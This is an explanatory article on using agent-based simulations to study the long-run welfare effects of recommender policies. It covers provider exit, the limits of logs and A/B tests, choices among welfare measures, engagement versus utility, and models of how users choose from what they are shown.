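# Simulating recommender ecosystems with agent-based models: what the simulations can and cannot tell us about long-run user welfare

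## What a recommender ecosystem is and why it is simulated

A recommender system picks the few items each person sees from a catalogue too large to browse. Video apps, music services, online shops and news sites all depend on one. A platform's recommender policy is the rule it uses to decide which items to show each user. Providers are those who supply the items, such as video creators, musicians, publishers and sellers. Users, providers and the policy make up a recommender ecosystem, in which each part reacts to the others. An agent-based model simulates this ecosystem with many individual users and providers who follow stated rules, and the overall outcome arises from their interaction. Researchers build these models chiefly to find out whether a policy that pleases users this week still serves them well after months or years, when their tastes have changed and some providers have left.

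YouTube is a useful example because it describes its policy publicly. Its help pages list two goals for the recommender, which are to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to maximise long-term viewer satisfaction. According to YouTube, the system learns every day from over 80 billion signals, including watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes and dislikes. Most of these signals are engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time and visits. Satisfaction surveys are meant to measure utility, or how good a video was for the person who watched it, which viewing time alone does not reveal. YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026) reports that the company paid creators, artists and media companies over 100 billion dollars in four years, and YouTube passes on 55% of advertising and subscription revenue through its partner programme. A channel's income therefore depends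 on how often the policy shows people its videos, and a channel that relies on that income also depends on the policy for its survival.

A recommender is trained on what people watch, and its recommendations affect what they watch next. This feedback loop can turn a small, temporary change into a lasting one. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In 2022 the platform had 28 celebrities record short clips telling viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of users, it raised the clips' ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m., and it removed the boost for each user once one clip had appeared. Among these users, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and usage stayed higher for weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues suggest that the old policy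 had rarely shown celebrity content to some people who would have liked it, so the platform lacked the data to correct this mistake until the clips supplied it. The random assignment establishes that the boost increased usage, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker, because later changes in what users' feeds contained are consistent with it but don't prove it.

### When the nearest match is the wrong one

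Providers add a complication, which a stylised model from Google Research illustrates. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) represents every user $u$ and every item as a point in one space, as many real recommenders do. The closer an item is to a user, the higher the user's affinity for it, which can be computed as a dot product or an inverse distance. Each provider $c$ makes a single item, so provider and item share a point. The model equates affinity with utility, and assumes that the platform knows every point exactly and that tastes do not change.

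Under these assumptions, the best policy gives each user the provider $c^*(u) = \arg\max_c\, u \cdot c$, which it can choose without considering other users. This policy is myopic, meaning it always shows the item that is best for the user now.

Boutilier and colleagues give an example in which providers react to the recommendations. There are eight users and two providers. Five users are nearest to provider P1 and three to P2, and a provider that attracts fewer than four users in a period leaves the platform. If the policy matches each user to the nearest provider, P2 leaves after the first period, and its three users have to settle for P1 from then on. If the policy instead sends P2 one of P1's users who is almost indifferent between the two, each provider has four users and stays.

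To compare the policies, let $\delta$ be the redirected user's loss per period, and let $\Delta$ be the loss per period for each of P2's three users once P2 has gone. Over $T$ periods, redirection causes a total loss of $\delta T$ and prevents a loss of $3\Delta(T-1)$, because P2 stays through the first period under either policy. If $T = 1$, nearest matching always wins. If $\delta$ is a tenth of $\Delta$, redirection is ahead by the second period, so a one-period evaluation would favor the policy that is worse over any longer period, however precise its measurements.

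Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that the example is unrealistic because it has no rival platform, no change in taste and no uncertainty. Equating affinity with utility is also crude. They remark in a footnote that a music service that did this would play a user's favourite song forever. The redirected user also gives up some utility for other people's benefit, so calling the result better requires a rule for adding up utility across people, which here is a plain sum. Still, the mechanism requires only that some providers are close to quitting and some users have little preference between providers.

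### What the logs leave out

Platforms keep enormous records of how users react to recommendations, and the easiest way to judge a new policy is to use those records. However, they cover only the items that a past policy chose to display, and *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (2025) explains that the rewards of all other items are missing.

*When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a recommender's selection of videos affects the behaviour recorded in its logs. It uses KuaiRand, a set of logs from a short-video app that occasionally replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The same 12,472 users and the same 5,486 videos were compared under both conditions. The mean watch ratio, roughly the share of a video that people watched, was 0.336 when the policy picked the video and 0.133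 when it was drawn at random. The ranking of content categories changed less, with a correlation of 0.78 between the two conditions. A modeller who fits simulated users to ordinary logs and ignores this selection will therefore create users who watch far too much of whatever they are shown.

Statisticians have a partial remedy, off-policy evaluation, which reweights the log to estimate how a different policy would have done. The standard estimator is

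$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward (say, a click), $a_i$ the item shown, $x_i$ the situation, $\pi_0$ the old policy and $\pi$ the new one. Items that the old policy seldom showed get a large weight. Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems*, a position paper mostly from the advertising company Criteo, work through what this does at scale. Take a million and one items, a thousand equally common situations and a billion logged impressions. The old policy shows its favourite 99% of the time and explores at random otherwise. Each situation then has a million impressions, of which 10,000 are exploratory, spread over a million items. If every item has a true click rate of 1%, about 100 of those exploratory impressions end in a click, nearly always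 on an item with a single showing. The old policy had a chance of one in 100 million of showing that particular item. So for a new policy that always shows it in that situation, one click carries a weight of $10^8$, and dividing by the million impressions gives an estimated click rate of 10,000%.

Engineers can cap the weights, but the estimate then depends largely on the cap. In 2021, Aouali and colleagues concluded that the method had had little effect on production systems. That may have been too harsh. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) calls the method a key tool, which firms apply to candidate policies before live tests, and works out how to design the old policy so that the estimates become more reliable. The dispute hardly matters for long-run questions, because even a perfect estimate of the next click would not show which providers would have quit under a policy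 the platform never ran.

### What a live test leaves out

A production A/B test, in which a platform randomly gives users one of two policies, avoids the selection problem but is usually too short to measure long-term outcomes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The participants all agreed that platforms care most about long-term business outcomes but cannot feasibly run ordinary tests long enough to observe them. A survey of 13 organisations, cited in the paper, found that most tests last two weeks or less.

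This is less damaging than it sounds, at least for the outcomes that platforms track. Most participants thought that effects seldom change sign over time. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. But the exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list include changes to content quality, which are among the changes that someone concerned with users' welfare most wants to evaluate. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and overtook the comparison group's after three months. When Facebook removed quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher by most measures after a month but lower after two years. Even the two months in the Netflix comparison is a short time for a content provider deciding whether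 to continue.

Both arms of the test also share the same providers, a defect that a longer test would not fix. Suppose the redirecting policy is put to an ordinary A/B test on the eight users from the earlier example. If the nearly indifferent user is in the treatment group, P2 gets its fourth user and stays for both groups. The comparison then registers the small loss to the redirected user but none of the gain to the other three. If that user is in the control group, P2 leaves both groups and the new policy appears to have no effect. In neither case can the test favour the better policy. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) makes the practical point that splitting users alone cannot measure effects on creators, because the treatment also affects the control group through the creators they share.

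The arms of an A/B test usually share training data as well. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, simulated 100 users and 1,000 items over 100 periods and found that, in the worst cases, an ordinary test exaggerated how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. Typically, one algorithm was benefiting from data that its competitor's exploration had produced. They also examined a real experiment that boosted recent content in some countries. Control countries whose viewing overlapped more with that of the treated countries also watched more of the recent content. They acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous causal evidence, but the pattern is what data leaking between the arms would produce.

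Platforms can prevent leaks between test arms by splitting providers along with users, so that each group of users sees only its own group of providers. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Snap measured the effect of this isolation by running the same policy in every arm. With 10% of viewers in the arm, cutting the catalogue from 70% of creators to 10% lowered viewing time on new, unfamiliar content by 12.3%. In an arm with only 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, the loss was 29.8%. Across the whole feed, the effect was about a tenth as large. In their model, much of the loss arises because the best match among a few candidates is worse than the best among many. If match quality has a heavy upper tail with index $\alpha$, an arm that keeps a fraction $p$ of the catalogue loses a share $1 - p^{1/\alpha}$ of its best-match quality, and a bigger platform does not reduce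 that loss.

### The simulation cycle

In a simulation the modeller controls the whole population and the calendar. Two policies can start from identical worlds, share no users, providers or data, and run for as many simulated years as the computer allows. Adomavicius, Leitner and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation*, describe a general loop for users, items and the recommender. With providers added, one round goes like this:

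1. Users arrive. The modeller has already given each of them tastes and habits, and some of them become active this period.
2. The policy scores the available items for each active user and shows the top few.
3. Each user chooses one of the items, something else, or nothing, according to a choice model, the rule that turns what a user sees into what the user picks.
4. Users and providers update. Tastes may shift and disappointed users may leave; providers may alter what they make, or quit.
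5. The policy retrains on the choices it has just recorded, either every round or at intervals.
6. The simulator records the outcomes, and the next round begins.

The record in the last step can include each user's utility, because the modeller wrote the formula for it. No real platform has this in its data. Recording utility this way is convenient, but it is also the weak point of the simulation, because the formula is an assumption.

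*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) applies this cycle to online shopping, starting from about a million real Amazon purchases by 2,191 regular buyers. In each step, a simulated shopper takes an item from the recommended list with a fixed probability $\eta$, and otherwise picks from a personal set made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% items from the shopper's own history and 20% unfamiliar ones. The recommender retrains periodically on the growing purchase record. Individual shoppers bought a wider range of products over time, while purchases overall concentrated on fewer items. It is unclear how much of this result reflects Amazon's customers and how much reflects the 40/40/20 split. The model also has no providers, and products stay in the catalogue whether or not anyone buys them, so it could not reproduce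 what happened to P2.

### The case for simulating anyway

Aouali and colleagues argue for simulation largely by pointing to the failings of the alternatives. Apart from reweighting, researchers without access to a platform rely on a simple test: they hide some items that a user chose and count how many of them the recommender lists. Many studies have found that these scores are poor predictors of the results of live experiments. Aouali and colleagues add that the scores measure the wrong thing, since the hidden items are mostly things people found for themselves, while platform developers need to know how people respond to a recommendation. And once developers tune a system to a score, the score tends to stop reflecting real performance. A simulated user, by contrast, reacts to whatever the new policy shows, so the developer can calculate the reward directly.

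Aouali and colleagues describe two uses for a simulator. A developer can run a simulated environment many times to check that a learning method finds the pattern in it, much as a programmer tests software, before training the method on real logs. Or the developer can fit the simulator closely to past recommendations, use it to find the best policy, and deploy that policy directly. Aouali and colleagues consider this second use too idealistic as stated.

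They also raise the objection that a good simulator demands as complex an understanding of users as the recommender does. They reply that testing an algorithm as one would test software needs only a reasonable simulated world, because a method that learns well in one world may well learn in another. This reply is fair for choosing between learning algorithms, but it does little to justify using a simulation to predict how users will fare in five years. For that question, the behaviour of the simulated world is the finding, so a wrong rule for when providers quit gives a wrong answer however well the algorithm learns. The case for simulating long-run welfare rests mainly on the lack of alternatives. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) similarly describes simulation as the primary method where online experiments are infeasible.

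Among the early simulators, RecoGym (2018) modelled shoppers who browse and click on ads, while Google's RecSim (2019) had modellers write by hand the rules for how users choose and how their interests respond. Adomavicius and colleagues point out that such platforms serve mainly to train and compare reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, and are less suited to studying large, varied populations. Later tools relied more on data. SOFA (2020) corrects logged ratings for selection bias before simulating from them, and RecSim NG (2021) lets modellers estimate users' hidden traits statistically. The newest simulators, such as Agent4Rec and, for short video, SimTok, use a large language model to play the user, given a profile and a history. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) describes language models as more flexible than rule-based users, but finds that many of these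 simulators still follow scripts. In *Autonomous Information Seeking*, Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026) found that, among papers on recommenders with language-model agents, the share using agents as simulated users rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025, or from about four papers to 23.

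## Choosing the question and the measure of user welfare

Before building a simulator, a modeller has to decide what question it should answer and what counts as a good outcome for users. Most simulations of recommenders have one of three purposes: to show that a mechanism could produce some effect, to compare policies under stated assumptions, or to forecast what will happen on a real platform. Each purpose requires a different kind of realism, so a simulation built for one can mislead when cited as evidence for another.

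### How much realism the question needs

*Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two models from outside the field. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a physical model of San Francisco Bay to find out whether a dam would make the city's water supply more stable. Hydraulic pumps, calibrated with measurements from the Bay, imitated the flow of water. The model indicated that the dam would not help the water supply and would do disastrous ecological damage downstream. Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation resembles no real city. Its simulated residents have only one preference, to live near people like themselves, which is enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods.

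The engineers needed realism because they wanted to know about one particular bay. Schelling needed control, because adding house prices and school districts would have made it harder to tell what was causing the segregation. Winecoff and colleagues warn that misplaced realism can defeat the purpose of an experiment in this way. But because Schelling's model leaves out such details, we can't use it to explain why any actual city is segregated.

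The example with eight users and two providers, in which nearest matching drove one provider out, is a demonstration like Schelling's. Its rules need only be plausible, and its effect needs to survive small changes in them. Simulation suits such questions because, as *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) points out, simulated datasets can be made to differ only in the feature under study, whereas real ones differ in too many ways at once.

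Comparing policies requires more, though still less than a forecast. The simulation has to rank the policies correctly, which it can do even when the amounts are wrong. In the eight-user example, redirecting one user wins in the long run as long as that user's loss per period is less than three times what each of P2's users would lose if P2 quit. A rough guess at the two losses is good enough, but the number of users a provider needs in order to stay has to be right. If it is three instead of four, P2 stays anyway and redirection is a pure loss. If it is five, redirection leaves each provider with four users and both quit. Anyone who uses a simulation to choose between policies should therefore find out which assumptions determine the ranking and focus data collection and effort on those.

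A forecast also has to get the amounts right, including how many providers are close to quitting and how strongly users react. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021), which takes an industry perspective, lists estimating the impact of a new system version as one use of simulation. The Bay engineers faced the same kind of question, and answering it requires the kind of calibration they did. According to *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), success in simulation does not give "carte blanche" to claim real-world success. Lin and colleagues add that a simulator can improve a recommender's test scores while misrepresenting real users, and that results calibrated on one population or type of content do not automatically transfer to another.

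Even a correct account of the mechanism may not yield a forecast. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, points to plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but does not let anyone predict when and where the next one will occur.

### Combining the utilities of different users

The choice of measure alone can determine the result. When Winecoff and colleagues replicated an earlier simulation, a one-line difference in how they measured homogenisation (how alike users' consumption becomes) led to the opposite conclusion. For welfare, the first choice is how to combine different people's utilities.

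Let $U^\pi(u)$ be the utility of user $u$ under policy $\pi$, averaged over a long run of periods. Four measures are common:

- Total utility is the sum $\sum_u U^\pi(u)$.
- Average utility is the total divided by the number of users.
- The worst-off user's level is $\min_u U^\pi(u)$.
- Maximum regret is the largest amount that any user loses compared with the policy that would have been best for that user.

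Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, write maximum regret as

$$MR(\pi) = \max_u \left[\, U^{\pi^*_u}(u) - U^\pi(u) \,\right],$$

where $\pi^*_u$ is the policy that maximises the utility of user $u$ alone.

Suppose there are three users and only two possible policies. Policy A gives the users utilities of (9, 9, 0), and policy B gives them (5, 5, 5). A has the higher total (18 against 15) and average (6 against 5). B is better for the worst-off user, who gets 5 instead of 0. B also has the lower maximum regret, which is the most any user loses by not getting the other policy (4 against 5). We can't use a simulation to determine which policy is better until we choose between these measures.

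Total and average utility always rank policies the same way when the population is fixed, but they can disagree when users can leave. If the third user leaves under policy A, the average among the remaining users rises from 6 to 9, and the minimum rises from 0 to 9. A simulator that counts only current users would therefore give a policy a higher score for driving away the user it served worst. A simple remedy is to keep counting users who leave, at whatever utility they get elsewhere.

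Boutilier and colleagues raise objections to each rule. Maximising the sum can leave some people with very little. In the eight-user example, it kept P2 available to its audience only because one of P1's users was almost indifferent. Without such a user, P2 would have dropped out under the same rule. Maximising the minimum can take a great deal from many people to help one. Regret depends on a baseline that the modeller has to choose.

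Limiting regret can also conflict with raising total user welfare. Mladenov and colleagues give an example with twelve users, where one provider has nine users and needs ten to survive. Moving one more user to that provider saves it, and each of the nine gains a small amount $\varepsilon$, but the user who moves loses $8\varepsilon$. Total welfare rises by $\varepsilon$, while maximum regret rises from $\varepsilon$ to $8\varepsilon$.

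All these measures also require one person's utility to be comparable with another's. Boutilier and colleagues note that this is usually assumed in recommender models. If a unit of utility for the third user is worth two of anyone else's, policy B's total becomes 20 and exceeds A's 18. The totals also depend on the shape of the utility function. Mladenov and colleagues allow for diminishing returns, where each further good recommendation adds less than the last. If 9, 5 and 0 are match scores and utility is their square root, the totals are 6 for A and about 6.7 for B. A modeller who chooses a curve like this builds some concern for equality into the sum, perhaps without intending to.

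### When more use means less welfare

These rules require a utility for each user, but platforms mostly have engagement data. Boutilier and colleagues observe that most recommenders rarely try to assess true utility and rely on proxies such as return visits. Mladenov and colleagues assume that, over long horizons, a platform gets the most engagement by giving users the most utility. This assumption is convenient because it would let a modeller use engagement as a stand-in for utility.

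Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how engagement can fail as a measure of welfare even when a platform's only goal is its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing that a guest has finished it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

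In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive system and a reflective one, and consumes a stream of items. The reflective system gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item while it is interested, and it remains interested after each item with probability $q$. Consuming an item means giving up $W$, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. After any item, the impulsive system takes over with probability $p$, and the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. They call $p$ the moreishness of the content.

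A session therefore has two phases. The user first spends an average of $1/(1-q)$ items wanting to be there, with a net gain of $\bar v - W$ on each. Then the impulsive system holds on for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, which cost $W$ each and bring nothing. Expected utility $S$ and session length $T$ are

$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

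The reflective system also decides whether to visit at all. It stays away if the expected utility is negative, and both quantities are then zero. With $W = 1$, $\bar v = 3$ and $q = 0.5$, more moreish content has the following effect:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that tracks session length would appear to keep improving until the user suddenly quit. Better content can also produce sessions of six items. If $p = 0$ and $q$ rises to 5/6, the user again consumes six items but gets a utility of 12, so session length alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

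A longer horizon does not solve the problem in this model, because the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero, which is just enough to keep them coming back indefinitely.

Appealing to impulse is not always harmful, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose $\bar v$ rises from 3 towards 4 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. Utility and session length then both increase until $p$ is about 0.29. Beyond that point utility falls, while sessions keep getting longer until $p$ reaches about 0.85. An increase in use can therefore accompany either a gain or a loss in utility.

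Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for users, there are two possible reasons. The content may be more moreish, or it may hold users' interest for longer while offering less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. Engagement is a good guide to utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, but few large platforms are likely to have content of roughly equal value.

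This model also demonstrates a mechanism, but Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate $p$, $q$ or $\bar v$ for any platform, so we cannot use it to estimate how much actual viewing is unwanted. They treat the reflective system's preferences as the person's real ones, which is reasonable but is an ethical judgment. The model assumes that tastes are fixed, whereas a recommender that changes what people like also changes the standard by which they judge it.

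### A recommender that can abstain

If more recommendations are not always better, a recommender could sometimes keep quiet. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, test this idea on outings to places such as restaurants, museums and parks, where a bad suggestion costs a wasted trip. They define the utility of an outing as its benefit minus the cost of getting there in time and money, plus a random term. Their recommender applies one of two criteria before it suggests anything:

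- Positive utility probability: suggest a place only if the probability that the outing has non-negative utility is at least $\alpha$.
- Regret minimisation: suggest a place only if its expected utility is within a set tolerance of the best alternative.

Regret here is the difference between two outings, whereas Mladenov and colleagues compare whole policies. If no place passes, the recommender makes no recommendation and the traveller chooses alone.

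The simulation has 250 travellers who all drive in a grid city, so popular destinations cause congestion. The recommender learns from their feedback for 59 days, and Uğurel and Yabe measure the results on day 60 and average them over five runs. They also include an "oracle" that has access to every traveller's true preferences.

| Policy | Mean utility per trip | Trips with negative utility | Suggestions withheld | Travellers worse off than with no recommender |
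|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33% | 39.7% |
| Positive utility, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62% | 32.2% |
| Regret minimisation | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45% | 31.3% |
| Oracle | 0.377 | 17.6% | 41% | 27.8% |

The standard recommender barely improves on having none. Its advantage of 0.037 is smaller than the standard deviation of its results between runs, and it leaves almost as many travellers worse off as better off. Using either welfare criterion closes about half the gap between the standard recommender and the oracle, and reduces the share of travellers worse off by about a fifth. Uğurel and Yabe put these improvements at two thirds and 30%, but the figures in their tables give smaller ones. With $\alpha$ at 0.9 or above, the recommender is so cautious that it never suggests anything, which leaves travellers with their own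 choices.

Uğurel and Yabe then changed 35 settings one at a time, and the policies kept the same order by mean utility in 34 cases. The exception was doubling the recommender's uncertainty about users, which pushed regret minimisation below the standard recommender. This is good evidence that the order does not depend on the details of the ranking formula or the catalogue. However, none of the changes altered the travellers' utility function. That function and both welfare criteria subtract travel cost from benefit, while the standard recommender gives travel cost little or no weight, so the criteria could be expected to do better. The simulation adds an estimate of how much better they do, but that estimate holds only for travellers who value outings in this way.

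### Who wrote the utility function?

Every simulation of user welfare calculates utility from a formula that its author wrote, so its results can't establish what is good for people. If the formula equates utility with viewing time, the policy that produces the most viewing will come out best, but adding a penalty for unwanted viewing may reverse that result.

Epstein replies to such critics that anyone who predicts how a social process will unfold is already using a model, usually one with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency. When they ask whether he can validate his model, he suggests answering, "Can you validate yours?" If the assumptions are explicit, other people can replicate the result, change an assumption to see what happens, or test a wide range of values to find where the conclusion changes.

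This is a good argument for writing the utility function down. It applies to platforms too, since a team that launches whatever raises viewing time has adopted a utility function without stating it. But the argument does not show that any particular function is right, and a sweep covers only the possibilities somebody thought of.

A sweep is still useful because it can turn a vague disagreement about welfare into a question that data could answer. For example, suppose two policies in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues both have $q = 0.5$. One shows content with no moreishness and a value of 3 per item, which gives a utility of $6 - 2W$ per session. The other shows content with $p = 0.5$ and a value of 3.6 per item, which gives $7.2 - 3W$. The moreish policy is better only if $W$ is below 1.2, so two people who disagree about these policies may be disagreeing about $W$, the value of the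 users' time elsewhere.

Surveys can supply some of the missing numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they want to spend on a platform and comparing the answers with the time they actually spend. In their model the difference is $p/(1-p)$, so someone who wants two items and consumes six has a $p$ of 0.8. Surveys after each session can also show whether satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, in which case the content is probably both valuable and moreish. For outings, Uğurel and Yabe propose surveys on how far people will travel for different activities, and focus groups to identify harms such as frustration and lost trust, which are hard to express in a formula. Such data is scarce compared with engagement logs, so it is better suited to setting a few parameters than to scoring every recommendation.

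In deactivation experiments, researchers get some people to stop using a platform and compare them with people who carry on, which measures the platform's benefits against those of the activities it displaces. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies in which people who stopped using social media did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. Their own model does not explain why anyone would be happier. Its reflective system visits only when it expects to gain at least as much as it would elsewhere, so taking the platform away should make nobody happier on average. To reproduce the finding, a modeller would have to add something like habit, which Kleinberg and colleagues mention as a possible extension, or let users misjudge how a visit will turn out. A modeller can run the same experiment in a simulator by removing a random group of users for a month and comparing their utility with everyone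 else's. If the removed users all end up much worse off, unlike the people in the real studies, the utility function probably overstates the platform's value.

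## Modelling how users choose from what they are shown

The choice model determines which items simulated users pick, and users benefit only from the items they pick. A wrong choice model can therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about welfare, even if the utilities are right.

### From utilities to picks

Under the simplest rule, each user picks the item with the highest score. Because people tend to look at the top of a list first, the modeller can reduce each item's value according to its position:

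$$i^* = \arg\max_i\, f(n_i)\,V_i,$$

where $V_i$ is the utility the user expects from item $i$ and $n_i$ is its place in the list. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, for instance, use $f(n) = n^{-0.8}$, which cuts an item's value to 57% in second place and 42% in third. Suppose an item worth 1 is at the top. An item worth 2 beats it from second place (1.15 against 1) but loses from third (0.83 against 1). The rule also depends on where the utility scale starts. If we add 10 to both values, the better item loses from second place too (6.9 against 11), although the user's preferences are the same.

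Softmax, also called the multinomial logit model, makes the choice random. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) describes it as the standard model and notes its extensive use for recommender systems. The probability that a user picks item $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{V_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. Near zero, users almost always pick the best item, and at very high temperatures they pick blindly. For three items with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the results are:

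| Choice rule | Item worth 2 | Item worth 1 | Item worth 0 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Softmax, $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.85 |
| Softmax, $\tau = 1$ | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 |
| Uniformly random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

The temperature $\tau$ can determine which policy gives the higher expected utility. Suppose one policy shows an excellent item and two worthless ones, with utilities (2, 0, 0), and another shows three decent items, with utilities (1.5, 1.5, 1.5). The first policy is better if $\tau$ is below about 1.1, and the second is better if it is above.

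A modeller cannot infer the temperature from choices alone, because choices depend only on the ratio $V/\tau$. Utilities of 4, 2 and 0 at a temperature of 1 produce the same choice probabilities as utilities of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 0.5, but the first set gives twice the welfare. To fix the scale, the modeller needs some other measure of utility, such as ratings or a survey.

The table also counts randomness as error, so users would do better if they always took the top item. But softmax also follows if users add a random amount, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each item's utility and pick the highest total. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, explain that this random amount stands for the part of utility that analysts cannot observe. Under this interpretation, a user who passes over the "best"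 item has a good reason. If the random amounts average zero, expected utility is $\tau \ln \sum_j e^{V_j/\tau}$, which is 2.41 at a temperature of 1 and 2.07 at 0.5. A higher temperature makes users better off because the more their unobserved tastes vary, the more they gain from choosing for themselves. Both interpretations predict the same picks, so choice data cannot show which is right.

Softmax also assumes that the ratio between two items' probabilities never depends on what else is on the list. Krause and Oosterhuis cite empirical studies that find this assumption inaccurate in many settings. Suppose the policy adds a near-copy of the top item to our list at $\tau = 1$. Softmax gives the original and the copy 80% of picks together, up from 67% for the original alone, and cuts the middle item's share from 24% to 15%. Real users who wanted the middle item would have little reason to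 switch. A simulator built on softmax would therefore reward providers for filling lists with near-copies.

The distribution chosen for the random amounts affects which items lose most from competition. Krause and Oosterhuis compare softmax with the exponomial model, using three items with the same utility gaps as ours. When only the best and worst items are on the list, the worst item gets 11.9% of picks under both models. When the middle item is added, the worst item's share falls to 9.0% under softmax and 5.3% under the exponomial model. Data from the two-item list could not distinguish the models, but with three items the exponomial model predicts an audience about two fifths smaller for the weakest provider, which could decide whether that provider reaches its viability threshold.

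Krause and Oosterhuis also tested the effect of fitting the wrong distribution. On synthetic data from 500 users choosing among 500 items, the fitted models still ranked items almost perfectly, but their choice probabilities across the catalogue could be far off. Softmax may therefore be good enough for identifying which items people prefer, but it is riskier for predicting audience sizes. Their own method, which learns the distribution from the data, did well in these tests, but each simulated user made up to 500 choices, and many real logs contain far fewer per user. All of these models require a record of every item on the list each user saw. Public datasets with such records include those from the marketplace finn.no and the 2024 RecSys Challenge.

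### Choosing nothing, or ignoring the recommender

In the models so far, users have to pick something, so they consume just as much when the recommendations get worse. To let users pick nothing, the modeller adds a constant $c$ to the softmax denominator. The probability of picking an item is then $s/(s+c)$, where $s = \sum_j e^{V_j/\tau}$. With our three items, a temperature of 1 and $c = 1$, users pick nothing 8% of the time. If only the worthless item is on the list, they pick nothing half the time. To estimate $c$, the modeller needs records of users who saw a list and left without picking anything. Even with those records, the modeller can only estimate how good the items are relative to whatever else the user might have done.

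Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model of this kind to five weeks of viewing by about two million Netflix users in the United States, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. Each day, a user watches one title or nothing. In simplified form, the utility of title $j$ for user $i$ is

$$U_{ij} = a_i \cdot b_j + \beta_j r_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

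where $a_i$ summarises the user's viewing history, $b_j$ describes the title, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the random amount. If the homepage recommends the title, $r_{ij}$ is 1 and the title gets a bonus of $\beta_j$. The full model has separate bonuses for three areas of the homepage.

Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to watch them anyway, so the bonus is hard to separate from taste. To separate them, Zielnicki and colleagues rely on the random variation that the recommender introduces in order to learn. They checked the result with an experiment that showed some categories more often on the homepage and others less, using eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of where the displaced viewing would go, including to not watching at all, had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened. This is good evidence that a softmax can predict how real users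 switch between titles, at least for modest changes over a few weeks.

It is less clear how much of the bonus to count as welfare. On average, recommending a title triples the chance that a typical user watches it. In a softmax, tripling a small probability takes a bonus of about $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, which is more than the gap between neighbouring items in our example. If people learn from the recommendation that a title suits them, some of this bonus may reflect real enjoyment. If the recommendation only catches their attention, counting the bonus credits the recommender with utility that nobody experiences. Zielnicki and colleagues think recommendations do both, and they avoid precise claims about welfare because the implications depend on the mechanism.

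A cruder approach is the one in the Amazon shopping simulation, where users follow the recommender with a fixed probability $\eta$ and otherwise choose for themselves:

$$P(i) = \eta\,P_{\text{rec}}(i) + (1-\eta)\,P_{\text{own}}(i).$$

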